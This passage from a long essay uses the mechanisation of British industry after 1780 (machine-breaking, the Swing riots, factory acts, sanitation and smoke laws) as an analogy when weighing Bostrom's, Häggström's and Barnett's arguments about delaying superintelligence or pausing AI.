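Both groups put the added risk of dying well below the limit, so science is worth continuing, leaving extinction aside. With extinction included, the answer depends on which group's forecast is right. If the experts are right, people who value humanity's future at more than 500 years of present welfare should prefer the pause, and many people would value it that highly.

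Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent, and recommends speeding up science while working separately to reduce its dangers. But Clancy declines to multiply that 6 per cent by the value extinction would destroy, distrusting models that go so far beyond experience. On Bostrom's impersonal view, the result of that multiplication could decide whether faster science is worth the risk. The expert forecasts also come from only 14 people, and nobody will be able to check them for decades.

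How much risk is worth taking also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Clancy describes an example by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare has a ceiling, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. On the second assumption, an extra pound was worth far more to a labourer in 1780 than it is to most people in Britain today, so a poor society has a stronger reason not to wait.

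### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of delay from a person-affecting view, which here counts only people already alive. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence under human control would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

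The 97 per cent threshold depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The threshold also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, so it doesn't count against a delay that makes the launch safer.

In Bostrom's analysis, each year of delay gives each person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the technology arrives, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the technology's risk by enough to outweigh that loss. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best delay in the simplest model is about nine years, which brings the risk down to about 19 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the best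 delay, and expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from haste than comfortable young people.

The two papers reach such different conclusions mainly because they count different people. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would care more about speed, since people now alive might die before the benefits arrived. This case for speed was much weaker for cotton mills than it is for an AI that might extend life by centuries, because nobody in 1780 could reasonably have hoped that spinning machines would cure ageing. For a technology that makes life 10 per cent better without lengthening it, Bostrom's formula allows a risk of death of at most 9 per cent.

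Bostrom warns that the models do not support any particular policy. They leave out future generations and treat the launch date as one person's choice. A badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, is not satisfied by these warnings. He calls the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still publishing it. This objection concerns Bostrom's choice of question and does not show that the calculation is wrong.

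Häggström's other objections are more serious. Many people care about what happens after they die, but Bostrom's models leave out their concern for future generations. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does include a version in which extra years matter less to people who already have many, but substantial risks are often still acceptable in that version.

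Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. But a delay also imposes a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might have lived to see a cure. And future generations cannot vote. In the spinning districts of 1780, a majority might well have chosen to delay the machines, since the people with the most to gain from them had not yet been born.

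## Whether industrialisation could have been slowed

The sixth premise of the argument for delay is that a government, or someone else, could have carried it out without doing worse damage. In Britain, the task would have fallen to Parliament, local magistrates or crowds. The guilds that controlled production in many European towns had little hold on the new industries, and Manchester and Birmingham had no guilds. Hardly anyone in the spinning districts could have voted for a delay, because only about 3 per cent of the people of England and Wales had the vote in 1780.

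### Who had the power

Parliament had the legal power to restrict machines. A Tudor law from the 1550s still forbade gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, although a prosecution under the old rules failed in Wiltshire in 1795. Parliament also tried to slow industrialisation abroad. Skilled artisans could not legally emigrate until 1824, and manufacturers could not freely export textile machinery until 1843. Some people evaded these laws. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year.

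Some machines would have been much easier to restrict than others. An Act of 1775 extended James Watt's steam engine patent to 1800, so a government that wanted few engines could have bought the patent and refused most licences. Water-powered mills were easy to find because they stood several storeys high beside a river. A spinning jenny, however, was a wooden frame that a carpenter could copy and a family could keep in a cottage, so enforcing a ban would have meant searching people's homes.

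Parliament increasingly favoured the manufacturers. In 1809 it repealed the old protections for woollen workers, including the rule that employers must hire people who had served an apprenticeship. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* reports that one of the petitions that followed supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures but achieved nothing.

Even someone who saw industrialisation coming might not have known what to do about it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well and hopes to have a lasting, foreseeable effect on today's world. Garfinkel doubts that the man could have done much. A technology can be enormously important without giving anyone leverage. People have leverage only when more than one outcome is possible and the one that occurs will last.

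This is a good objection to delaying the mills for the sake of the twentieth century, but not to a delay meant to help the spinners of 1780, because its results would have appeared within a few years. The twelve men who founded a committee against the slave trade in London in 1787 are also a partial exception. They had the lasting effect they intended, but they did it by opposing slavery, without trying to slow the machines.

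### Machine-breaking before and after the Luddites

Workers without votes sometimes delayed new machines for years through protests, strikes and machine-breaking. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use there until the late 1780s. In Wiltshire, strikes and arson in 1802 persuaded all but the most determined clothiers to do without gig mills and shearing frames for several years. The West Country's cloth industry declined relative to Yorkshire's during this period. The protests probably contributed, but the industry had other weaknesses and they were probably not the main cause.

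In 1792, after threats from weavers, a fire destroyed a Manchester factory that housed 24 of Edmund Cartwright's power looms. Some historians think the attack delayed power weaving, although the early looms also worked badly. Whatever its cause, the delay prolonged the boom in handloom weaving.

The Luddites began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Knitters had used such frames for two centuries. As Griffin explains, most machine-breakers did not oppose technology as such. The knitters objected to low pay, untrained workers and wide frames that made cheap, inferior stockings. When they attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they broke the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. In Yorkshire, by contrast, the croppers who trimmed cloth by hand attacked shearing frames because the machines replaced them.

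The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813 for various crimes. Midlands Luddites had broken about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames and won higher pay for a while. The croppers lost completely, and by their own count the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817.

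### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success in resisting the threshing machine. They earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain out of the husk with a flail, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break these machines. More than 3,000 incidents, many of them fires, followed across 45 counties over the next two years, and some farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing".

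Machines were one of several grievances, along with low wages and meagre poor relief. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (*Rage against the Machines*, 2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

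Something else about the parishes with machines could explain that difference, so Caprettini and Voth also compared soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, though they had been no calmer before then. If soil affected rioting only through the machines, each recorded machine caused about 6.5 riots.

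The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is far too high to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably too high because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If about one machine in nine was recorded across all parishes, the effect of each machine was closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large.

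The link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. If it is right, slowing the threshing machine alone would have spared labourers much hardship, but slowing industry as a whole would also have removed their best alternative to farm work.

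Some magistrates and farmers gave way to the rioters. In Norfolk, magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, replied that the law should protect the machines like any other property. Courts sent 505 people to Australia and had 19 executed. Yet according to Griffin, threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the start of the 1840s. A 2017 version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and technology adoption slowed for decades in the riot areas. The main text of the 2020 article does not repeat this, so a delay of ten years is the safer estimate.

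The ten-year delay in the use of threshing machines probably cost farmers little. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that the machines were hardly profitable. Farmers also paid the local tax that supported labourers without winter work, so part of what a machine saved them in wages went to poor relief. Nearly all the damage came from the riots and the punishments that followed, and a tax on threshing machines might have achieved the same delay without anyone being hanged or transported.

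### Fear of revolt in France

French machine-breaking began in earnest with the Revolution. On 14 July 1789, the day the Bastille fell in Paris, woollen workers marched into a suburb of Rouen and burned textile machines. By autumn, crowds in the area had destroyed more than 700 jennies. In September, rioters in Troyes murdered the mayor, who had been accused on placards of favouring machines. The city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the next day, though this put at least 800 people out of work. Local manufacturers turned to linen and fine handwoven cotton, and did not invest much in machines again until about 1800.

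The historian Jeff Horn argues that fear of revolt changed how machines spread in France. British manufacturers could count on the army, but French ones had seen an attack on a workshop become part of a revolution. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of Horn's 2006 book, reports his view that the state therefore intervened and France industrialised along a different path. Horn still thinks the Revolution was good for the French economy overall.

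The destruction around Rouen affects Allen's comparison of spinning jennies in France and Britain, because his French figure dates from 1790, just after the riots. Even with the 700 destroyed jennies added back, France had less than a tenth as many as Britain, so low French wages remain the better explanation for the gap at that date.

Fear of workers' hostility may also help explain why France was about a generation behind Britain in textile technology by 1815. But France had been at war for most of the time since 1792, and its manufacturers had struggled to get raw cotton. Some historians think workers' hostility was never a serious obstacle. Troyes is the clearest case of fear having an effect, because its rulers gave their reason, but it was only one town.

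### Three official delays

Governments elsewhere slowed technologies on purpose without a revolution. One was the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once and threatened guild weavers. At the guilds' urging, the Holy Roman Emperor banned it across Germany in 1685. Another emperor renewed the ban in 1719, and Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765. In Switzerland, Basel's council had allowed it from about 1670 over its own guild's objections, and the city became one of Europe's main ribbon producers. The ban therefore kept some German weavers in work for decades, but Germany lost trade to Basel.

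China's government resisted railways for about twenty years. Officials feared that foreign troops and merchants would use them, and that boatmen and carters would lose their livelihoods. In 1877 the authorities bought a short line that British merchants had built near Shanghai without permission, and tore it up. By 1895, when Japan defeated China in war, China had a few hundred kilometres of track and Japan had more than 3,000. The delay made it harder to move soldiers, and to move grain during famines. Foreign powers obtained railway concessions from the weakened government after the war, so the delay had postponed foreign control of the railways but not prevented it.

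In Britain, the Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Road authorities and horse owners had reason to want this, since heavy engines broke up road surfaces and frightened horses. Parliament dropped the national flag rule in 1878 and freed light vehicles from the old limits in 1896. Petrol cars had gone on sale in Germany only in the late 1880s, so the Act delayed them in Britain by less than ten years. Britain started making cars late, which people often blame on the Act, but by the 1930s it was making more than France, the early European leader. The law probably saved some roads and prevented some accidents. It may have done more harm by discouraging light steam carriages in the 1860s and 1870s than by delaying petrol cars, but nobody can say how good those carriages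 would have become.

None of these delays required tyranny, but two of them gave an advantage to a rival. Only the British one was mainly about safety.

### Rivals, incumbents and enforcement

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett makes several objections to a long pause on AI that also apply to a pause on mills. The first is that rivals who don't pause gain an advantage. He compares a pause to the effort to abolish tax havens, which fails because any country that refuses to cooperate attracts capital from the others. The temptation to break a pause grows with the value of the technology.

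Britain's rivals would have gained less from a British halt to mechanisation than a minister in 1780 would have feared, when Britain was at war with France, Spain and the American colonies. Ricardo later warned that discouraging machinery would send capital abroad. But at French wages, a British halt would not have led the French to build thousands of jennies. Rivals might have gained more from a halt to the water frame, which saved more labour, and a halt lasting fifty years would have given them time to adapt the machines to their own costs.

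A second objection is that interest groups take over the rules. Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History* attributes resistance to innovation to two groups: people whose assets a new technique threatens, and intellectuals who oppose it on principle. They usually work through politics or force, since they would lose in the market. The guilds' ban on ribbon looms fits this account. But established users of a technology can also profit from slowing it. If Parliament had forbidden new mills in 1780 and left the existing ones running, which seemed the gentlest option under Steel's rules, Arkwright and a few others would have had the market to themselves and good reason to lobby to extend the ban.

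Temporary measures can also become permanent. Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became a complete phase-out. Barnett acknowledges that other pauses ended quickly, including the voluntary one that biologists began in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. An expiry date would therefore have helped, but a future Parliament could have removed it.

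The most worrying objection is about enforcement. Barnett argues that a long ban on AI might need a world government and intrusive surveillance, because the technology keeps getting cheaper. In his example, a ban makes computer hardware eleven times as expensive, but the price halves every two or three years, so it returns to its pre-ban level after seven to ten years. Policing would have to become stricter to keep the ban equally effective.

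Spinning jennies posed a similar problem on a smaller scale, since they were cheap and easy to hide, but large mills did not. Repression also counts against industrialisation as it happened, because Britain used soldiers, spies and the death penalty to protect machines from the people they displaced. Halting new mills would have needed inspectors and perhaps some troops, but it might well have needed less force than the government used in 1812.

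### Modern restraint and the case of nuclear power

States have given up more technologies than most people realise. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists cases such as weather control as a weapon, radioactive dust against enemy troops, and most of the 31 to 38 programmes in which countries pursued or considered nuclear weapons. Such cases are easy to miss because unbuilt weapons leave little trace, and people may later assume they would never have worked.

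Most of these examples are weak evidence that a minister in 1780 could have slowed industrialisation. Maas points out that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it. Cotton machines had many private owners and made money almost immediately. Of these conditions, only public dislike was present, and the people who disliked the machines had no power.

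American nuclear power is a closer comparison because it was a profitable civilian technology that many companies wanted. Regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and the country's nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. Stricter rules were one cause, along with high interest rates, slower growth in demand for electricity and, later, cheap gas. The American economy still more than tripled in size between 1978 and 2023. The country could control construction through licensing, without a police state, because a reactor is enormous, expensive and impossible to hide.

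The halt did damage because power companies burned more coal and gas instead. A large reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, and generating that much from coal releases about 8 million tons of carbon dioxide. American companies cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered. If 100 of them had replaced coal plants, they would have avoided about 800 million tons a year, roughly a sixth of recent American emissions. The true figure is probably lower, since companies cancelled some reactors because nobody needed the electricity.

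Fossil fuels also kill people through air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. A delay can therefore do more harm than the technology would have done, even when it is easy to enforce and the rest of the economy keeps growing.

The effect of slowing a technology depends on what people use instead. With fewer steam engines in 1800, British mill owners would have relied longer on water wheels, which made no smoke. The steam engine would have been among the easiest machines for a government to control and, until about 1830, among the cheapest to do without.

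## Correcting or redirecting a technology instead of slowing it

The seventh premise of the argument for delay is that no milder policy would have worked as well. Britain could have let the machines spread and used laws and public works to reduce their harms, which is roughly what it did in the end. It could also have encouraged some machines and fuels over others. If either policy would have protected people about as well as delay, Britain did not need to slow industry down.

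### The case for correcting harms as they appear

*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is the best-known defence of policy by small corrections. Lindblom imagines an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could list everything society values, rank it all and compare every possible policy, from full price controls to none, but nobody has the time or knowledge to do this properly. A more practical official picks a simple goal, such as steady prices, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, tries one and adjusts it when something goes wrong. Lindblom called this muddling through and thought it the better method. It seems well suited to a transformative technology, because people can respond to harms as they notice them, without having to predict them.

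Officials who compare only a few options may overlook something important. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom answered that every important interest has a watchdog who will press officials to consider it. *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson, 2011) points out that Lindblom said very little about another danger, that officials will do nothing.

Aaron Wildavsky, also a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation (preventing harms before they happen) with resilience (learning from harms and recovering from them). He usually prefers resilience, since people discover many dangers only by using a technology, and a rule that prevents its harms may also prevent its benefits. He adds that taking risks makes a society richer, which itself saves lives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the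 Modern World* summarises the point that wealthier people can buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. An expensive safety rule can therefore kill more people than it saves, a possibility that Sunstein also raises.

Wildavsky makes an exception for dangers that people can predict and know how to address, where he favours prevention, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book. Some harms of the mills met both conditions. Anyone could predict that very long hours would injure small children, and the remedy was to shorten their working day. By Wildavsky's rule, Britain should have limited children's hours before the mills spread, though it did not need to slow the mills themselves.

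Wildavsky notes that society has grown safer even as new hazards kept appearing, and infers that new technologies must do more good than harm. Short replies that some of this improvement came from governments that monitored public health and acted in advance. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who receives them. For example, when injuries to children led Parliament to require fencing around machinery, the fencing protected later workers but did not undo those injuries.

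Correction can work only if people notice the harm, trace it to a cause, and can undo it or at least stop it before it gets much worse. The victims, or someone who speaks for them, also need enough political influence to make the government act.

### Children in the mills

The harm to mill children was easy to notice and trace, as Percival's doctors showed in 1784. In 1802 Parliament limited parish apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours' work a day and told magistrates to appoint visitors to inspect the mills. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, reports that appointments declined, visitors rarely submitted reports and owners increasingly failed to register their mills. The Act of 1831 extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under eighteen, but it too lacked means of enforcement, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*.

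In 1833 Parliament admitted that mill owners had evaded the earlier laws, partly because no officer was specifically responsible for enforcing them. The new Act, which Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833* reproduces, banned children under nine from textile mills, except silk mills, and limited most of those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. The limit took effect in stages over thirty months, starting with the youngest children, which gave owners time to adjust. Four inspectors could enter any mill by day or night. England did not register births until 1837, so few children could prove their age, and a surgeon had to certify that each child looked at least as strong as an ordinary nine-year-old.

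Four inspectors could not watch 4,000 mills, and many owners evaded this Act as well. Penalties were small. In one case in The National Archives, a Burnley employer was fined £3 plus £1 in costs for employing two young people without certificates, and the authorities dropped one summons because of the state of trade.

But the inspectors also had to report every year, and Parliament kept amending the law. In 1844 it cut children's working day to six and a half hours, with three hours of school, and made owners fence dangerous machines, as UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes. It also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. The 1847 Act limited women and young people to ten hours. Some owners then spread those hours in relays between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, which made the limit easy to evade. Parliament closed this loophole in 1850 by fixing when the working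 day began and ended, according to the factory inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*.

These repairs are a good example of fixing problems piecemeal, but they came late. A child who started work in a mill at nine in 1784 would have been fifty-eight when the Factory Act of 1833 passed.

Historians disagree about how much the laws achieved. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), the economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued that child labour in textile mills was falling before 1833 because of rising wages and better technology, including the move from water to steam power. Water mills often stood in remote valleys where adult workers were scarce, and Nardinelli estimates that children made up about 21 per cent of their workers in 1835, compared with 14 per cent in steam mills. According to the factory inspectors' figures, child labour also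 fell sharply once enforcement began, with children under thirteen going from 15.9 per cent of textile workers in 1835 to 7.9 per cent in 1838.

You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, doubt that the drop was so large. They searched the 1851 census for children named in the records of two big cotton firms, and found that it had failed to record about a third of them as workers. After correcting for this in cotton alone, they estimate that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851. The inspectors had counted 56,000 in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. At the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9 per cent in 1838 to 22 per cent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 per cent in 1844. The number of children there stayed roughly level from 1845 until 1860 and fell only after that.

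New machines moved children to other tasks more than they replaced them. With improved spinning frames, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire no longer needed children to join broken threads, but in 1851 it still employed 36 children in winding, carding and mule spinning, a different spinning method whose machines were less developed. Quarry Bank was larger and more modern than most mills and could more easily afford the schooling that the law required for child workers, so smaller mills may have stopped employing children sooner.

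This dispute is mainly about how many children worked, but the laws had a clearer effect on how long they worked. The children in You and Tertzakian's records worked six and a half or seven hours a day, whereas twelve or more had been common before 1833. Even if the number of children barely changed, their hours fell by nearly half. Better machines can't explain the drop, because the new hours matched the legal limit.

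Poor data may also have led some studies to underestimate how much child labour laws reduced the number of working children. In the United States, studies using census samples gave mixed results. *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, by Feigenbaum and Russo, used the complete census records from 1880 to 1930 and found large effects.

Children could not vote, but they had influential allies, including the aristocratic MP Lord Ashley. Adult workers also had their own reasons to support the laws. Doepke and Zilibotti note in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* that children competed with unskilled adults for work, which held down the adults' wages. The handloom weavers had much less success in Parliament, which never gave them the minimum wage they asked for.

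### Sewers and clean water

Disease in towns was harder to trace to its cause. In 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report connecting it with filth and bad drainage, but he believed that the smell itself made people ill. Acting on this belief, officials in the late 1840s flushed London's sewers into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank, and probably added to the deaths in the cholera epidemic of 1848 and 1849. Better drains still reduced disease, because they carried away the sewage along with the smell. When cholera returned in 1866, it was worst in the part of east London where the new main sewers were unfinished and a water company had supplied unfiltered water.

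The Public Health Act of 1848 gave towns the power to build sewers and waterworks but mostly left the decision to them. Local taxpayers would have to pay, and many towns did little. Parliament required towns to provide them in 1872 and 1875. It had acted much faster in the hot summer of 1858, approving London's main sewers within weeks when the stench of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament.

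The most detailed estimate of what this spending achieved comes from Chapman (2018), *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*. Chapman used towns' outstanding loans per head to measure what they had built. Towns that had borrowed more had higher death rates, but unhealthy towns also had more reason to build, so Chapman compared each district with itself in other decades, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. By this method, the spending explains about 30 per cent of the fall in mortality between 1861 and 1900.

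That figure may be too low, since some towns built sewers because they expected deaths to rise. To correct for this, Chapman used each district's borrowing in the previous decade to predict its current borrowing, and measured the effect of the predicted part alone. The estimate then rose to between 45 and 60 per cent. This higher estimate is less secure because it assumes that past borrowing affects current deaths only through current infrastructure, and Chapman acknowledges several reasons to doubt this.

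Other results support the conclusion that sanitation mattered. Spending accounts for nearly all of the fall in deaths from waterborne diseases between 1871 and 1900, and for up to 30 per cent of the fall from airborne ones. It had no detectable effect on deaths from violence or childbirth, or on mortality in the surrounding countryside. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) uses a different measure of what towns had built and also finds that sewers were associated with lower mortality after 1880.

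Chapman's findings complicate Wildavsky's claim that wealth makes people safer, because wealth seems to have protected townspeople mainly when councils spent it on sanitation. Once Chapman allowed for infrastructure, changes in the taxable value of a town's property, a rough measure of its wealth, had almost no effect on its death rate. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s, Hull was spending about twice as much per head on sanitation as Sunderland, and its people lived three years longer.

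### Acid gas and coal smoke

Alkali works made soda for soap and glass and gave off hydrochloric acid gas that killed trees and crops for miles around. In 1838 a Liverpool jury found one of these works to be a public nuisance. The manufacturer William Gossage had already invented a tower in which falling water absorbed the gas, but owners had little reason to use it carefully. In 1862 Lord Derby, a former prime minister with large estates near the works, persuaded the House of Lords to hold an inquiry. The Alkali Act of 1863 required works to capture at least 95 per cent of the gas. The first inspector, the chemist Robert Angus Smith, found that most works were soon capturing more than the Act required.

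Conditions for correction were very favourable. The gas came from fewer than a hundred works, an inspector could measure it, and an effective remedy already existed. Owners could turn some of the captured acid into bleaching powder and sell it, and the victims included some of the most powerful landowners in England. Even so, the Act covered only one gas, and other fumes kept damaging the countryside as the industry grew.

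Coal smoke was much harder to control because it came from millions of fires. An 1821 Act made it easier to prosecute the owners of smoky steam engines, and the Public Health Act of 1875 also covered factory smoke. But prosecutors had to show that the smoke was black, owners could plead that they had done what was practicable, and many magistrates were manufacturers. The laws did not apply to household fires, which most people were unwilling to give up.

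London's air may have begun to improve before Parliament passed an effective law. In 1903 the climatologist Frederick Brodie reported that London's foggy days had increased through the 1870s and 1880s and then declined. He credited gas for cooking and heating, electric light and stricter enforcement of the smoke laws. His critics suspected that the weather had changed or that the records were unreliable. Clay and Troesken (2010), in *Did Frederick Brodie Discover the World's First Environmental Kuznets Curve?*, found that other evidence, including sudden rises in weekly deaths, was consistent with Brodie's explanation.

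The improvement did not prevent the smog of December 1952, which killed about 4,000 Londoners by the official estimate and perhaps 12,000 by later ones. The Clean Air Act of 1956 finally let councils control smoke from homes and helped householders pay for cleaner fireplaces.

### Whether the long gaps support delay

| Harm | Documented | Effective action | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwork of mill children | 1784 | 1833 | 49 years | Much shorter hours, but many children still at work in 1851 |
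| Disease in towns | 1842 | 1875 | 33 years | Lower death rates, though a fifth of towns still had no sewer loans in 1903 |
| Acid gas from alkali works | 1838 | 1863 | 25 years | Works captured over 95 per cent of the gas, but other fumes continued |
| Coal smoke | 1661 | 1956 | 295 years | Much cleaner air, with London's last great smog in 1962 |

The length of these gaps depends partly on the dates chosen. Counting from 1819, when a parliamentary committee began to investigate smoke from steam engines, shortens the last gap to 137 years. But with any reasonable choice of dates, each harm continued for at least a generation after people knew about it.

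Slower growth might have meant that fewer people lived through those years. Suppose a town of 100,000 people in 1800 grows by 2 per cent a year and gets sewers in 1875. By then its inhabitants have lived a total of about 17 million years without them. If the town grows by 1 per cent a year instead, the total is about 11 million, a third less. But if slower growth also delayed the sewers by 25 years, to 1900, the total would again reach about 17 million, and the gain would be lost.

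Whether poorer towns would have built their sewers later is therefore crucial. In *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales*, Chapman shows that a lack of wealth only partly explains the delay in building. By 1885, ten years after the law required towns to provide sewers and water, only 64 per cent had borrowed for sewers and 40 per cent for water. Between 1887 and 1903 the average town's tax base grew by about 40 per cent, while new loans to towns rose from £4 million to £18 million a year. Chapman attributes much of the rise in lending to cheaper credit, as the average interest rate towns paid fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent in the 1890s. Parliament could have brought the investment forward by subsidising loans.

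Cheap credit may have depended on industry. In Allen's 2009 account, capital was scarce until mill owners had saved enough of their profits, so a country that industrialised later might have paid high interest rates for longer. Industry also supplied the iron water mains and the steam engines that pumped London's sewage. The Romans built sewers without these, but not for a city of three million people. A general slowdown would probably have postponed the sewers, though nobody can say whether the delay would have been longer or shorter than the break-even point.

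Slowing industrialization would also have required a government willing to act. Parliament did not pay for factory inspectors until 1833, so it was unlikely to forbid new mills in 1780. A Parliament willing to forbid them could have shortened children's working hours instead. So the slow pace of correction is a weaker argument for delay than it seems, because the same political obstacles hindered both.

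A cap on new mills, however, is easier to check than a limit on children's hours. Anyone can see a new mill, but an inspector has to get inside to learn how long the children work. A weak government might therefore be able to slow a technology that it could not regulate. This is the strongest argument for a temporary cap on new mills, to give the government time to appoint inspectors and build drains.

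The seventh premise fails for mill hours, acid gas and waterborne disease, because milder measures worked once Britain seriously tried them. Warming is different, because it met none of the conditions for correction at the time. But correction failed there because people didn't know enough, and a cautious minister in 1780 wouldn't have known enough either.

### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It relies on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives now and its remedy arrives in fifty years. Delaying both by twenty years still leaves people unprotected for fifty years. Bringing only the remedy forward by twenty years shortens the dangerous period to thirty years, without giving up any of the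 benefits.

Instead of slowing industrialization, a government in 1800 could have paid for drains, vaccination and research into ventilation. But protective inventions can encourage people to take more risks. The miners' safety lamp of 1815 made explosions less likely in any given part of a mine. Mine owners then used it to work seams that had been too dangerous before, and explosions kept killing many miners.

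### Who decides what machines do

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that a technology does not by itself determine whether workers gain from it. Machines can replace workers, or they can make workers more productive and create new tasks for them. In their view, the people with power choose between these paths and often choose the one that suits them. Ordinary workers shared in the gains from industry only after they had organised and won political rights, and after technologies had created new kinds of work.

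Several episodes in the cotton industry fit this account. According to the historian Maxine Berg, Arkwright's water frame began as a small machine that people could turn by hand at home. Arkwright used his patent to restrict it to mills with about a thousand spindles. In the 1820s Manchester employers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a self-acting spinning mule to break the power of striking spinners. Organised workers also affected the outcome. The spinners' unions survived, and many of their members kept well-paid jobs minding the new machines.

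Power does not explain everything. Allen's argument that high British wages made labour-saving machines profitable works even if no employer wanted to weaken his workers. Wages also began to rise in step with output around 1840, when unions were weak and most working men could not vote, which Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on power does not easily explain. They can reply that railways and engineering were creating new work by then, but that explanation depends on the technology as much as on power.

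If power decides the direction of technology, redirecting a technology faces the same difficulty as correcting its harms. The landowners and merchants in Parliament would have chosen which machines to favour, and in 1812 they made frame-breaking a capital crime.

### Machines and fuels available in 1800

Even a well-meaning government might have picked the wrong machine. The size limit that the rioters of 1779 tried to impose on jennies was plausible, but even small jennies took work from women with spinning wheels, and the boom in handloom weaving depended on cheap yarn from the mills.

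William Radcliffe, a Stockport manufacturer, tried to redirect weaving technology soon after 1800 to keep the work in weavers' cottages. He and his mechanic, Thomas Johnson, developed a faster handloom and a machine that coated the lengthwise threads with paste before weaving. Power looms had saved little labour until then, partly because they had to stop while a worker coated the threads. Radcliffe's machine removed the need for these stops, which helped power looms replace the cottage weavers he had meant to protect.

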